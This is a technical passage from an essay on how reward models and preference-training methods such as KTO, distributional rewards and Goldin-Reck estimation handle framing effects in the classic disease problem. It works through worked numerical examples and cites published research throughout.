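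Some respondents may not regard the vaccine's victims as fully wronged, since the disease would have killed them anyway. A clearer test of doing harm would offer two vaccines that each save all 600 patients. One kills 400 people who were never at risk from the disease, and the other has a 2/3 chance of killing 600 such people. The developer should also offer the option of using neither programme. In either vaccine case, someone who counts a caused death as more than 1.5 times as bad as an allowed one should choose neither, if only the number of deaths and their cause matter. If people often reject both programmes when the vaccine kills but almost never do so under the ordinary "die" wording, they probably did not read the ordinary wording as describing killing.

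Each respondent should answer one version before seeing another. In the trolley problem, most people favour an action that kills one person to save others, but in the footbridge problem they disapprove of an action with the same consequences. The usual explanation is that the death is intended only in the footbridge problem. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016) found that participants who considered the problems side by side abandoned that distinction and either accepted action in both or rejected it in both. A respondent who sees the vaccine and the disease together might likewise give up a distinction that affected their separate answers. If the developer compares separate groups first and shows both versions afterwards, it can measure this change instead of mistaking the revised answers for the original ones.

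If the answers do depend on the stated cause, more questions can identify the principle behind them. All the deaths in the next table result from the vaccine, and both options in each row cause the same number of deaths on average.

| Choice | Special cost of certain killing | Fixed cost of killing anyone | Less weight for each further death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 die for certain, or a 2/3 chance that 600 die | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |
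| A 90% chance that 400 die, or a 60% chance that 600 die | Tie | 60% chance that 600 die | 60% chance that 600 die |
| 400 die for certain, or an equal chance that 200 or 600 die | Tie | Tie | Equal chance that 200 or 600 die |

The last row needs the largest sample. With an exponent of 0.88, the weighted loss is 192 for the risky option and 195 for the certain one, so even people who give less weight to each further death might barely notice a difference. It would also help to ask them directly whether the 600th death matters less than the first.

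Testing for incomplete preferences requires a different question, because the usual format forces people to choose. The developer can add the answer "either programme would be acceptable" and ask again after raising the number of certain survivors from 200 to 210. People who were exactly indifferent should now choose the sure option. People with incomplete preferences may still say that either is acceptable, under both wordings. If respondents reject that answer and choose the sure option under one wording and the gamble under the other, incomplete preferences are a less likely explanation, and the developer should ask them what the wording changed.

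Their reasons would matter for the ministry's adviser. If the reason is "The vaccine would be killing them," an official can check whether the vaccine would cause the deaths and say so in the question, and the adviser can then respond to that fact however the official words the rest. The reason "I wanted to be sure that some people lived" applies to the sure option under both wordings, so the adviser should mention it even to an official who asks only about deaths.

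## Reproducing the judgments or averaging them

A developer can also skip these tests and train on the answers as people gave them. The reward model then learns to reproduce the framing effect if it can distinguish the two wordings, and otherwise learns an average of the answers to both.

### What the reward model learns

The formula given earlier for turning scores into choices is the Bradley-Terry model. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. With β set to 1 and a single pair of options, the best fit is

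d = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of people who chose the sure option and d is its score minus the gamble's. The table adds an unequal mix of wordings to the three gaps given earlier.

| Training data | Share choosing the sure option | Score gap d |
|---|---|---|
| Saved wording only | 72% | ln(0.72/0.28) ≈ 0.94 |
| Die wording only | 22% | ln(0.22/0.78) ≈ −1.27 |
| Both pooled, half saved wording | 47% | ln(0.47/0.53) ≈ −0.12 |
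| Both pooled, 80% saved wording | 62% | ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49 |

The last two rows describe people with the same tendencies. The preferred programme changes because somebody wrote more of the questions in terms of survivors, and the developer may not know what proportion of the questions were written that way.

If the wording is in a model's input, training also pushes the model to use it. The usual measure of fit is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. Guessing at random gives 0.693. With equal numbers of each wording, the pooled score gives 0.691, which is hardly better. A separate score for each wording gives 0.560.

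A reward model usually converts text into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes a score from it, so two texts with the same representation get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, prove that the error of such a model has exactly two parts. The first is the information lost when texts that people judge differently get the same representation. The second comes from comparisons that no single set of scores can fit. A finer representation tends to reduce the first part and increase the second.

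The disease problem can show both parts if the wording is treated as part of the options rather than the question. Merging "200 people will be saved" with "400 people will die" into one option produces the pooled score. Suppose instead that the model scores each description separately, and the developer also asks people to compare the two descriptions of each programme. People who see that the descriptions match split evenly. The sure option must then score 0.94 higher than the gamble in the "saved" descriptions, the gamble must score 1.27 higher than the sure option in the "die" descriptions, and the two descriptions of each programme must score the same. No four scores satisfy all these conditions.

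With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit misses every share by about 12.5 percentage points. It predicts that 59% choose the sure option under the saved wording instead of 72%, and that 63% prefer the sure option described by its survivors to the same option described by its deaths. Treating the wording as part of the question removes the conflict, because the model can then score the options separately for each wording.

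In experiments on three real preference datasets, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total error at an intermediate level of detail. They also show that training the representation and the scores together is not guaranteed to find that level. A developer therefore can't tell from the training method alone whether a model has learned the effects of wording or averaged over them.

### When the model cannot see the wording

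Some developers store only the programmes and the choice, without the sentence that the respondent read. The wording then becomes hidden context, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define in *Distributional Preference Learning* as anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input. Their examples include the respondent's identity and momentary irrationality. In one hypothetical case, a college-admissions chatbot learns from students, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which spares the majority a little reading but deprives the minority of information they may need to afford college.

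When judgments made under different framings are pooled, standard reward learning provably combines them by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the other options, and the learned scores rank options in the same order. With two options, the one preferred in most of the pooled judgments ranks higher. With three or more, the order of two options can depend on how they compare with a third.

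Suppose 47% of people prefer the sure option, which saves 200 people, to the gamble, and a developer adds a programme that saves 199 people for certain. The same 47% prefer the new programme to the gamble, and everyone prefers the sure option to the new programme. If all pairs are equally common in the data, the sure option wins 47% of its comparisons with the gamble and 100% of those with the new programme, an average of 73.5%. The gamble wins 53% against each. The sure option now scores higher than the gamble, although nobody's preference between the two has changed. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, warn that this weakness matters for chatbots, whose candidate responses are often nearly identical.

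Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, offer a partial remedy, which is to give less weight to options that closely resemble others in the data. This would stop ten paraphrases of "200 people will be saved" from counting ten times. But it would not settle how to weigh the "saved" wording against the "die" wording, because they define near-duplicates as options that are close together and that every annotator values almost equally, and people respond differently to these two wordings.

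The pooled score may not match the average of what people want under each wording. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it ranks options correctly by average value if the hidden context changes each option's value independently and in the same way. Wording doesn't meet this condition, because one change of words affects both programmes at once. They also prove that no method can always recover the average ranking from comparisons alone, because a comparison records which option someone prefers but not how strongly. For example, if 47% of people overall choose the sure option, they could be two equal groups in which 72% and 22% choose it, with an average gap of −0.16, or two equal groups in which 93% and 1% choose it, with an average gap of −1.0.

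The loss can be large. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the pooled reward as belonging to a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's comparisons. They compare the average benefit a method achieves with the best average possible. If each person supplies one comparison, every method has some population for which the best possible average is at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

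times what the method achieves, where benefits range from 0 to 1. At β = 5, this is about 2.5. It is a worst case and says little about a typical population. In the disease problem, though, the mythical user is easy to recognise as someone almost indifferent between the programmes, while the students leaned clearly one way or the other under each wording.

### From scores to recommendations

The reward model only scores answers, but when the developer trains the adviser to score well, a small difference in scores can become a firm recommendation. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse". In their example, 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another, and a model trained only to maximise the score will always give the first.

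Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. If training reaches the best possible result, the odds that the adviser recommends the sure option are

starting odds × exp(d / k)

where k is the strength of the penalty. Take k = 0.1 and an adviser that initially recommends each programme half of the time. Under the saved wording it will recommend the sure option more than 99.9% of the time, and under the die wording almost never. People's answers differed by 50 percentage points, and the adviser's recommendations differ by nearly 100. An adviser that "reproduces" the judgments in this way shows a much stronger framing effect than the people it learned from.

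A different problem with the pooled score is that, in a close case, the starting model can determine which option the adviser recommends more often, even though nobody asked it to judge the programmes. With a gap of −0.12, the same adviser recommends the sure option 23% of the time, compared with the respondents' 47%. If it had started out recommending the sure option 80% of the time, it would end at 55%.

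Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with a reward for varied answers, which makes the best adviser recommend each option as often as the reward model predicts people would choose it. On two language models, their method reduced a measure of mismatch with the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 and from 1.16 to 0.68. For the disease problem, it would restore the rates of 72%, 22% or 47%. Those rates would match the data, but the ministry would get different recommendations when it repeated a question.

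### A training objective borrowed from prospect theory

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a well-known training method, is named after the psychologists who devised the disease problem. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) replaced comparisons between responses with a label on each response, desirable or undesirable. Their objective measures each response against a reference point and flattens out for large gains and losses, as prospect theory does. In models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or outperformed direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on comparisons.

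The gains and losses in KTO's formula are changes in how likely the model is to produce a response, compared with the starting model, so KTO does not teach a model to treat deaths as losses. Its loss-aversion settings are equal by default, and Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend weighting desirable examples at least as heavily as undesirable ones. They also say that a value function based on money gambles almost certainly differs from how people judge text.

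KTO does treat contradictory answers differently from DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when people disagree about two responses, DPO can favour the minority's choice if the starting model leaned strongly enough towards it, as in the 55% example above. With equal settings, KTO pushes towards the majority's choice, which they concede is hard to reconcile with many theories of fairness. If the wordings were mixed equally, KTO would push towards the gamble because it made up 53% of the answers.

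*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) later added prospect theory's account of how people misjudge probabilities. It shows that a limit on the size of training updates, which developers had introduced for stability, is a special case of this distortion. Its versions of several training methods matched the results of training on fresh samples from the model and ran up to six times faster. These results are useful for training, but they don't help settle whether a framed judgment about lives is right.

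### Keeping a distribution of scores

A developer can keep a range of scores for each option instead of combining conflicting answers into one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that give each option a distribution of possible scores, either as a mean and a variance or as probabilities for a set of fixed values. A wide distribution is a sign that something missing from the input affects people's answers.

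They tested this on a dataset in which some people had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, but the model wasn't told which instruction each person had followed. The text explained 89% of the variation in the scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method detected the missing instruction. A developer could use the same statistic on stored programme choices to find questions where the wording may matter, then go back to the original text.

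But comparisons alone don't determine the size of the spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all predicted choices unchanged. They solve this by adding two labels to each response, which record whether it passes a low and a high standard of quality.

Suppose that 80% of people call the sure option at least acceptable and 30% call it good, while 60% call the gamble at least acceptable and 50% call it good. If "acceptable" starts at a score of 0 and "good" at 1, the sure option has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.7, and the gamble has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 3.9. These figures predict that 46% of people choose the sure option, close to the pooled 47%. They also show that opinion is much more divided about the gamble.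 Fang and colleagues took their labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. For the disease problem, labels from people would be safer, because a model may itself respond to the wording.

Using the spread requires another value judgment. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution, so that responses on which the two instructions conflicted scored badly. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, the reward model then preferred the harmful answer 13% of the time, down from 25%, and judged helpfulness almost as well as before. In the example above, the same rule scores the sure option about −1.1 and the gamble about −8.2. It would recommend the sure option because people disagree less about it, which is a poor reason to give up a chance of saving all 600.

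A single mean and variance also cannot represent two separate clusters of opinion. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a model whose distributions can have several peaks, and finds that multiple peaks are more common for responses that strongly divide annotators. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead train a small set of reward models, each representing a consistent view, and weight them so that, for any pair of responses, the share of models that score one higher matches the share of people who prefer it.

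For pooled answers to the disease problem, models with 47% of the weight would rank the sure option higher, and the rest would rank the gamble higher. These shares could come from two groups with different preferences or from people who all choose according to the wording. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many populations fit the same comparisons and don't claim to recover the true one.

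They suggest several uses for such a set. An adviser could present the main views together, which would suit the ministry by showing it the case for each programme. The adviser could also pick the view that matches a user's stated preference, provided that it doesn't treat the word "die" in a question as a preference. Or it could choose a view at random according to the weights. Halpern and colleagues recommend this especially for creative work, where variety is useful, but variety has no obvious use for an official deciding about 600 lives.

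### Arguments for reproducing the answers

People who want an adviser to reproduce framed judgments can appeal to deference. Developers collect human judgments because they do not trust themselves to write down the right values, so they should hesitate to overrule the judgments they get. Conitzer and colleagues raise this worry about correcting behavioural effects in general. They say correction seems to assume that such effects hide people's "true" values, and they ask whether those values correspond to anything real. They also ask whether correction might remove valuable information or let someone deliberately discard inconvenient feedback. For example, a ministry that already favoured the gamble could call caution under the "saved" wording a bias and have it removed.

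There may also be no neutral wording to use instead. In DeKay's experiment, complete descriptions still left a difference of about 10 points between the two wordings, so even a careful developer influences the answer by choosing one. On this view, keeping the answers to both wordings is more honest than choosing one and calling it neutral.

These arguments give a developer reason to keep the original data and to be open about corrections, but they don't justify making the recommended programme depend on an official's wording. The respondents answered a question an experimenter had worded, and none of them proposed a rule that ministries should gamble whenever a question mentions deaths. Many of the people who showed the framing effect in Frisch's experiments said the two versions should be treated alike, so deferring to them means giving both officials the same recommendation.

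Reproducing the judgments is more worrying because no wording is neutral, so whoever describes the problem also decides the answer. After the training described above, changing "200 will be saved" to "400 will die" is enough to reverse an almost certain recommendation. An official could do this on purpose, and the change would be hard to challenge because both sentences are true.

### Two towns

Reproducing the answers can also lead to more deaths when an adviser handles related decisions separately. Tversky and Kahneman used a pair of money gambles to show that framing can lead people to choose a plainly worse combination, and the following example adapts that pair. Two towns, each with 1,000 people, face a fatal disease. One official describes the first town's options by lives saved, while another describes the second town's options by deaths.

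| | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First town | 240 people will be saved | 25% chance that all 1,000 are saved, 75% chance that nobody is |
| Second town | 750 people will die | 25% chance that nobody dies, 75% chance that all 1,000 die |

Without probability weighting, prospect theory's value function gives a higher value to the sure option in the first town (124 against 109) and to the gamble in the second (−327λ against −339λ). Most people chose the corresponding pair of options in the money version. An adviser that copied this pattern would produce the first row below.

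| Choices | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option in the first town, gamble in the second | 240 + 1,000 = 1,240 survivors | 240 + 0 = 240 survivors |
| Gamble in the first town, sure option in the second | 1,000 + 250 = 1,250 survivors | 0 + 250 = 250 survivors |

The opposite pair has ten more survivors at the same odds. If survivors under the sure options are chosen by lot, that pair is also at least as good in advance for every individual. Each resident of the first town has a 25% chance of living instead of 24%, and each resident of the second town has a 25% chance either way.

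This mistake depends on the wording. Both towns have the same gamble, a 25% chance that all 1,000 people live, and the second town's sure option saves ten more people than the first's. An adviser that prefers saving 240 people to the gamble, and more survivors to fewer, must also prefer saving 250 to the gamble. A consistent adviser might choose the sure option in both towns or gamble in both, but it could not choose the worse pair, which is the sure option in the first town and the gamble in the second.

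A defender of reproduction could reply that the adviser should consider both towns together. In the money version, everyone chose the better combination once they saw the combined amounts, and an adviser could do the same addition. But the two officials may ask on different days, in separate conversations. And an adviser that tracked every related decision and chose the best combination would no longer be following the wording of each question, so it would have given up reproduction in the cases where reproduction does harm.

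### When an average is a reasonable compromise

Averaging avoids this problem if the adviser gives each programme one score, however an official describes it, and that score rises with the number of survivors. It also has a more positive justification. A developer who can't tell which wording brings out people's considered preferences can treat the question as uncertain. If q is the probability that the answers to the saved wording are the right guide, the expected score gap is

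0.94q − 1.27(1 − q)

This favours the sure option when q is above about 57%, compared with 56% for pooled answers. The thresholds differ slightly because pooling averages people's choices before converting them into scores. More importantly, q is a judgment the developer can state and defend, while the mix of wordings in a dataset may be accidental. But the formula assumes that a point on one wording's scale is worth as much as a point on the other's, which comparisons cannot confirm.

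A weighted average also has a technical advantage over other compromises. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so a developer can add the same constant to both scores under one wording and still fit the data equally well. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that only a weighted sum of different groups' rewards always leads to the same best policy, whichever of these equally good fits the developer uses.

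If the developer uses the cautious-sounding rule of judging each programme by the lower of its scores under the two wordings, adding a constant to the scores under one wording can change the ranking. Suppose the sure option scores 0.94 under the saved wording and 0 under the die wording, while the gamble scores 0 and 1.27. The lower score is 0 for both programmes, so they tie. Adding 1 to both scores under the saved wording makes the gamble win by 1 to 0, and subtracting 1 instead makes the sure option win by −0.06 to −1. People's choices are the same in all three cases, and a weighted average would give the same ranking in each.

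Averaging reduces the influence of wording but does not remove it, because whoever controls the training questions can still change the weights by how they word them. That person has to do so before the adviser is in use, and others can inspect the questions afterwards. If the adviser reproduces framing, an official using it can change the result each time by rewording the request.

### When there is no preference to average

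The compromise makes sense only if the answers are evidence of preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that inconsistent choices can be informative. Someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A because different contexts bring out different legitimate considerations, and training on that figure can be defensible. But they point out that the same kind of statistical model also fits people with no preference and people whose answers depend on features an AI should not learn, such as surface wording. A pooled share of 47% could come from any of the populations below.

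| Population | Share choosing the sure option: saved, die | What the pooled score of −0.12 means |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers almost at random | 47%, 47% | Nothing about their values |
| People disagree, but each has a firm view | 47%, 47% | A narrow majority wants the gamble |
| Answers depend on the wording | 72%, 22% | The developer used equal numbers of each wording |

The 1981 results rule out the first two as complete explanations, because the shares differ between the wordings. They do not show whether people in the last group have a preference that one wording obscures, or values that do not rank the programmes. In the second case, there is no preference for the average to approximate.

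A single score also makes incomplete preferences look like a near-tie. If an adviser scores the sure option just 0.12 below the gamble, a slight improvement to the sure option, such as saving 210 people instead of 200, may be enough to reverse its recommendation. The adviser would then be telling the ministry that ten more survivors decide the question, even though respondents with incomplete preferences would still regard either programme as acceptable.

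## Correcting with the answers that do not change

An average of the answers to both wordings includes people whose answers depend on the wording. A developer can instead start from the answers that stay the same when the wording changes. Behavioural welfare economics, which studies what makes people better off when their choices are inconsistent, has methods for this. These methods require assumptions about whose answers to trust, but not a full theory of how wording influences people.

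### Ranking only what the wording cannot reverse

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposes the most cautious method. It counts option A as better than option B for a person only if that person never chooses B when A is available, under any wording or other condition. A respondent who chooses the sure option under both wordings therefore ranks it above the gamble. For a respondent whose choice changes with the wording, neither option ranks above the other.

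To apply the rule, a developer has to distinguish a change in wording from a change in the options. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else chose for the person. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. The wording of a questionnaire affects only the person who reads it, so it is a condition of the choice. By this test, "the vaccine will kill 400 people" and "the disease will kill 400 people" describe different programmes, while "400 people will die" and "200 people will be saved" describe the same one.

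The rule can still rank other options for frame-dependent respondents. Suppose that someone follows prospect theory with the exponent of 0.88, ignoring probability weighting, and that the sure option saves N of the 600 people. This person chooses the sure option in these cases:

Saved wording: N^0.88 > 1/3 × 600^0.88, so N must be at least 173

Die wording: (600 − N)^0.88 < 2/3 × 600^0.88, so N must be at least 222

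The gamble ranks higher if the sure option saves 172 people or fewer, and the sure option ranks higher if it saves 222 or more. The wording changes the ranking only when the sure option saves between 173 and 221 people, a range that includes the original 200.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice the person made. They also prove that a planner who follows their rule can't return to the starting point through a series of supposed improvements. An adviser that recommended changes only by this rule would never recommend replacing 200 certain survivors with the gamble and then replacing the gamble with 190 certain survivors. But it would have nothing to recommend to a ministry that had not yet chosen a programme.

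To rank the original pair, the developer has to exclude one wording, and the ranking depends on which one. If the die wording is excluded, 72% of the 1981 students prefer the sure option, compared with 22% if the saved wording is excluded. Bernheim and Rangel therefore want evidence from outside the choices that the person misperceived the options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road and are hit by traffic from the right. These visitors evidently had not seen the car, so nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit. The comprehension checks described earlier could supply similar evidence about individual respondents. Someone who thinks that the sure option in the die wording kills all 600 people has not judged that programme, so a developer can drop the answer.

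Bernheim and Rangel are more sceptical about asking people to settle the conflict themselves. They argue that a choice between one's earlier choices is just another choice made under particular conditions, and that choices alone can't show why it should take priority. In the earlier example, 95 people made their two answers agree after seeing both. On this view, their revisions would count only if these people said they had misread or overlooked something. That seems too strict for the disease problem, because people who have seen both descriptions still know everything they knew before, and they also know that the descriptions are equivalent.

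### Estimating preferences from choices against the wording

Bernheim and Rangel's rule needs each respondent's answer to both wordings, which the 1981 experiment did not collect. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to estimate what consistent respondents prefer when each person has answered only once. For the disease problem, their four assumptions are:

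1. Each respondent prefers one of the programmes, and the wording does not change which.
2. Chance decides who sees which wording.
3. Anyone who would choose the same programme under both wordings prefers that programme.
4. The wording pushes everyone the same way, so nobody would gamble under the saved wording and choose the sure option under the die wording.

The fourth assumption makes individual answers informative. The die wording pushes people towards the gamble, so anyone who chooses the sure option under it would also have chosen it under the saved wording. Likewise, anyone who gambles under the saved wording would always gamble. As before, let S and D be the shares who choose the sure option under the saved and die wordings. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, which gives

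always choose the sure option: D

always gamble: 1 − S

follow the wording: S − D

By the third assumption, the first two groups prefer what they choose. The share of consistent respondents who prefer the sure option is therefore

D / (D + 1 − S)

In the whole population, the share who prefer the sure option lies between D and S. It is D if everyone who follows the wording prefers the gamble, and S if they all prefer the sure option. The table gives this range for the 1981 figures and for the experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, in which 71% chose the sure option under one wording and 55% under the other.

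| | 1981 students | McKenzie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the sure option | 22% | 55% |
| Always gamble | 28% | 29% |
| Follow the wording | 50% | 16% |
| Consistent respondents who prefer the sure option | 22/50 = 44% | 55/84 ≈ 65% |
| All respondents who prefer the sure option | 22% to 72% | 55% to 71% |

Pooling the 1981 answers gave 47% because it treated the frame-dependent half as evenly split. In *The Analysis of Survey Data with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2019) conclude that pooling answers to randomly assigned wordings generally measures nothing useful.

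The two experiments favour different programmes, so a developer can't simply adopt the 1981 estimate. The range matters at least as much as the estimate, and in 1981 it runs from a large majority for the gamble to a large majority for the sure option. Most students preferred the sure option only if more than 56% of the frame-dependent half did, since 22% + 0.56 × 50% = 50%. In the later experiment, if the four assumptions hold, a majority prefers the sure option whatever the frame-dependent respondents want.

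DeKay's experiment allows a rough check because it used four styles of description for the same choices. If the assumptions hold and consistent respondents resemble everyone else, the estimate should be the same for every style.

| What the options mention | Choose the sure option: saved, die | Consistent respondents | Of these, prefer the sure option | Average of both wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
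| Standard text | 76%, 53% | 76% | 69% | 64% |
| All of both options | 75%, 65% | 90% | 72% | 70% |
| "200 saved" against "2/3 chance that none are saved", or "400 die" against "1/3 chance that none die" | 89%, 18% | 29% | 61% | 53% |
| "400 not saved" against "1/3 chance that 600 are saved", or "200 do not die" against "2/3 chance that 600 die" | 38%, 79% | 59% | 65% | 59% |

In the last row, the wordings swap roles because the framing effect runs the other way. The share choosing the sure option ranges from 18% to 89%, but the estimate stays between 61% and 72%, a narrower range than the average's 53% to 70%. However, the estimate rises with the share of consistent respondents. People who are easily swayed may like the sure option more than others do, or the rise may come from careless answers, which distort the estimate most when few respondents are consistent. The figures also pool all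 four of DeKay's topics, so they are only indirect evidence about lives.

### Extending the estimate to frame-dependent respondents

A developer who wants one figure for everybody has to work out what the frame-dependent respondents prefer. Goldin and Reck treat this as a selection problem, like estimating the wages that people without jobs would earn from the wages of those who have them. In the 2018 version of their paper, they studied a US firm that had switched from asking new employees to join its pension plan to enrolling them unless they opted out. Participation rose from 49% to 86%. By the formula above, 63% of employees were consistent, and 78% of these preferred to be in the plan. But groups with a larger share of consistent employees also had a larger share who wanted to join, so 78% was probably too high for the rest.

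Their first remedy is to match people on observable characteristics. The researcher groups people by characteristics such as age and pay, assumes that consistent and frame-dependent people within each group have the same preferences, makes a separate estimate for each group, and weights the estimates by group size. To see how much this can matter, suppose that the 1981 students had come from two equally large groups.

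| | Choose the sure option: saved, die | Consistent | Of these, prefer the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable with numbers | 60%, 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Uncomfortable with numbers | 84%, 4% | 20% | 20% |
| Everyone | 72%, 22% | 50% | 44% |

The 44% figure comes mostly from the first group because that group contains four fifths of the consistent respondents. If the two groups are weighted equally, the estimate for everyone falls to (50% + 20%)/2 = 35%.

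By matching employees in the pension data on pay, age, sex and race, Goldin and Reck estimated that 71% of the frame-dependent employees and 75% of all employees wanted to be in the plan. When they instead assumed that employees with little at stake follow the default, the estimates fell to 56% and 69%. The data do not show which assumption is right.

For a survey about lives, matching respondents on age and pay alone would probably not be enough. The developer would need characteristics that help explain both people's preferences and their susceptibility to wording, such as skill with numbers, willingness to take risks with lives in other situations, and whether they think an official has a duty to guarantee some survivors. Respondents should answer these questions before they see the disease problem, or its wording may affect their answers. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000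 people who answered over 500 questions, includes such information and answers to the disease problem. On a scale from 1 (strongly favour the sure option) to 6 (strongly favour the gamble), the averages were 2.85 under the saved wording and 3.84 under the die wording. The results were almost the same in a later wave. In an appendix, Goldin and Reck extend their method to rating scales by treating each point as a separate yes-or-no question.

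Their other remedy uses what they call a decision-quality instrument, a change in the conditions of choice that makes more or fewer people consistent without altering anyone's preferences. They suggest time pressure, or making people memorise a ten-digit number before they choose. The researcher compares the people who are consistent only under the better conditions with those who are consistent either way.

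DeKay's complete descriptions could serve as such an instrument. Replacing the standard text with the complete one raises the share of respondents who always choose the sure option from 52.5% to 65.1%, and the share who always gamble from 23.8% to 25.0%. The complete text therefore makes another 12.6 + 1.2 = 13.8% of respondents consistent, and 12.6/13.8, or 91%, of them prefer the sure option. If the 10% whose choices still change with the wording prefer the sure option at the same rate, about 74% of all respondents prefer it.

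This estimate divides one small difference by another, so it is imprecise. It also assumes that reading the complete text does not change people's preferences. Someone who read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" may have thought the complete text described a different programme, in which case their new answer would reflect new facts. Adding "exactly" to both versions would reduce this risk. Time pressure might be worse for questions about lives, because a rushed respondent may leave out a moral consideration that they would want to count.

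### A comparison with a neutral question

The disease problem has no known neutral wording against which to check such estimates, but some other questions do. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) uses an experiment in which about 600 people said whether they would be vaccinated against COVID-19. When the preselected answer was to keep an existing appointment, 30.3% declined vaccination. The share was 34.2% when the preselected answer was to remain without an appointment and 33.5% when no answer was preselected.

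Benkert and colleagues tried to predict the last figure from the other two. Their method gave 33.8%, compared with 31.5% from Goldin and Reck's formula and 32.3% from a plain average. It relies on people deciding more slowly when they are close to indifferent. Applied to the disease problem, it assumes that the two wordings push a truly indifferent person equally hard in opposite directions, so that person would take as long to choose the sure option under the saved wording as to choose the gamble under the die wording. The researcher looks for the time by which the share who have chosen the sure option under the saved wording and the share who have chosen the gamble under the die wording add up to 100%. For example, if those shares are 45% and 55% at 20 seconds, the estimate is that 45% prefer the sure option.

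The comparison is a reason not to assume that Goldin and Reck's formula always beats an average, but it supports little beyond that. With around 200 people per group, chance could easily move the neutral figure by 3 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the predictions. Benkert and colleagues drew 5,000 artificial samples from the data, and their method came closest in 56.7% of them, but they held the neutral figure fixed. They also used Goldin and Reck's formula without matching. Response times might be harder to interpret in the disease problem, since people may pause over "400 people will die" for reasons unrelated to how close they are to indifference.

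### Where the assumptions could fail

Random assignment is the only one of the four assumptions that a developer can guarantee. The first assumption fails if the wording changes what respondents think they are doing. Goldin and Reck give the example of someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. The season changes what the person wants, so it is not a frame. Similarly, if some respondents think the programme in the "die" wording kills people, their two answers can both express what they prefer, but the formula would discard them as products of the wording.

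Incomplete preferences also violate the first assumption, because Goldin and Reck assume that everyone prefers one option. If a respondent's values don't determine which programme is better, matching and instruments would estimate a preference that does not exist. Goldin and Reck accept that a researcher who thinks inconsistent people have no relevant preferences should estimate preferences only for consistent people. On that view, 44% is the final result for the 1981 students, and it describes only half of them.

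The third assumption fails when the same bias operates under both wordings. For example, people who distrust their arithmetic might choose the sure option every time, and the formula would count this as a preference for it. Some people with incomplete preferences may also choose the same programme twice out of habit. Answers that do not change are therefore unaffected by the wording, but they could still be mistaken.

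The fourth assumption is the easiest to test, because a developer can ask the same people both questions. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, about 4% of participants may have switched against the usual direction. The formula would have wrongly included them in two groups, those who always choose the sure option and those who always gamble. Without them, the groups make up 51% and 25% of participants respectively, and the estimate rises from 65% to 51/76, or 67%. Goldin and Reck prove that such people always pull the estimate towards 50%, so here it was slightly too low. In an earlier version of their survey paper, they add that the pooled average has a larger bias.

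Without both answers from each person, dropping the fourth assumption leaves a wide range for the share of the population that prefers the sure option. The range runs from D − (1 − S) to D + S, within the limits of 0 and 100%. For the 1981 students, it is 0 to 94%. With DeKay's complete descriptions, it is 40% to 100%, so a majority could prefer the gamble even though most people chose the sure option under each wording.

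Even if all four assumptions hold, consistent respondents may have different values from the rest. They may be the people with strong convictions, such as a belief that an official must never gamble with lives. Others may see good reasons on both sides and be swayed by the wording. Matching corrects for this only if the survey measures those convictions.

In the pension study, Goldin and Reck could compare their estimates with later behaviour. The groups in which fewer people seemed to want the plan were also the most likely to leave the firm within two years, before they could keep the employer's contributions. Staying out of the plan made sense for them, which supports the estimates. The disease problem doesn't allow this check, because respondents never experience the results of the programme they chose.

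### From an estimate to a training target

The simplest way to use the estimate is to replace the recorded answers to both wordings with one target share. With a target of 44%, the sure option scores ln(0.44/0.56) ≈ −0.24 relative to the gamble, compared with −0.12 for the pooled answers. Later training amplifies this difference. With the penalty strength of 0.1 used earlier, an adviser that starts out evenly split would recommend the sure option 8% of the time instead of 23%. With the 65% from the later experiment, the sure option scores 0.64 and the adviser would recommend it almost always.

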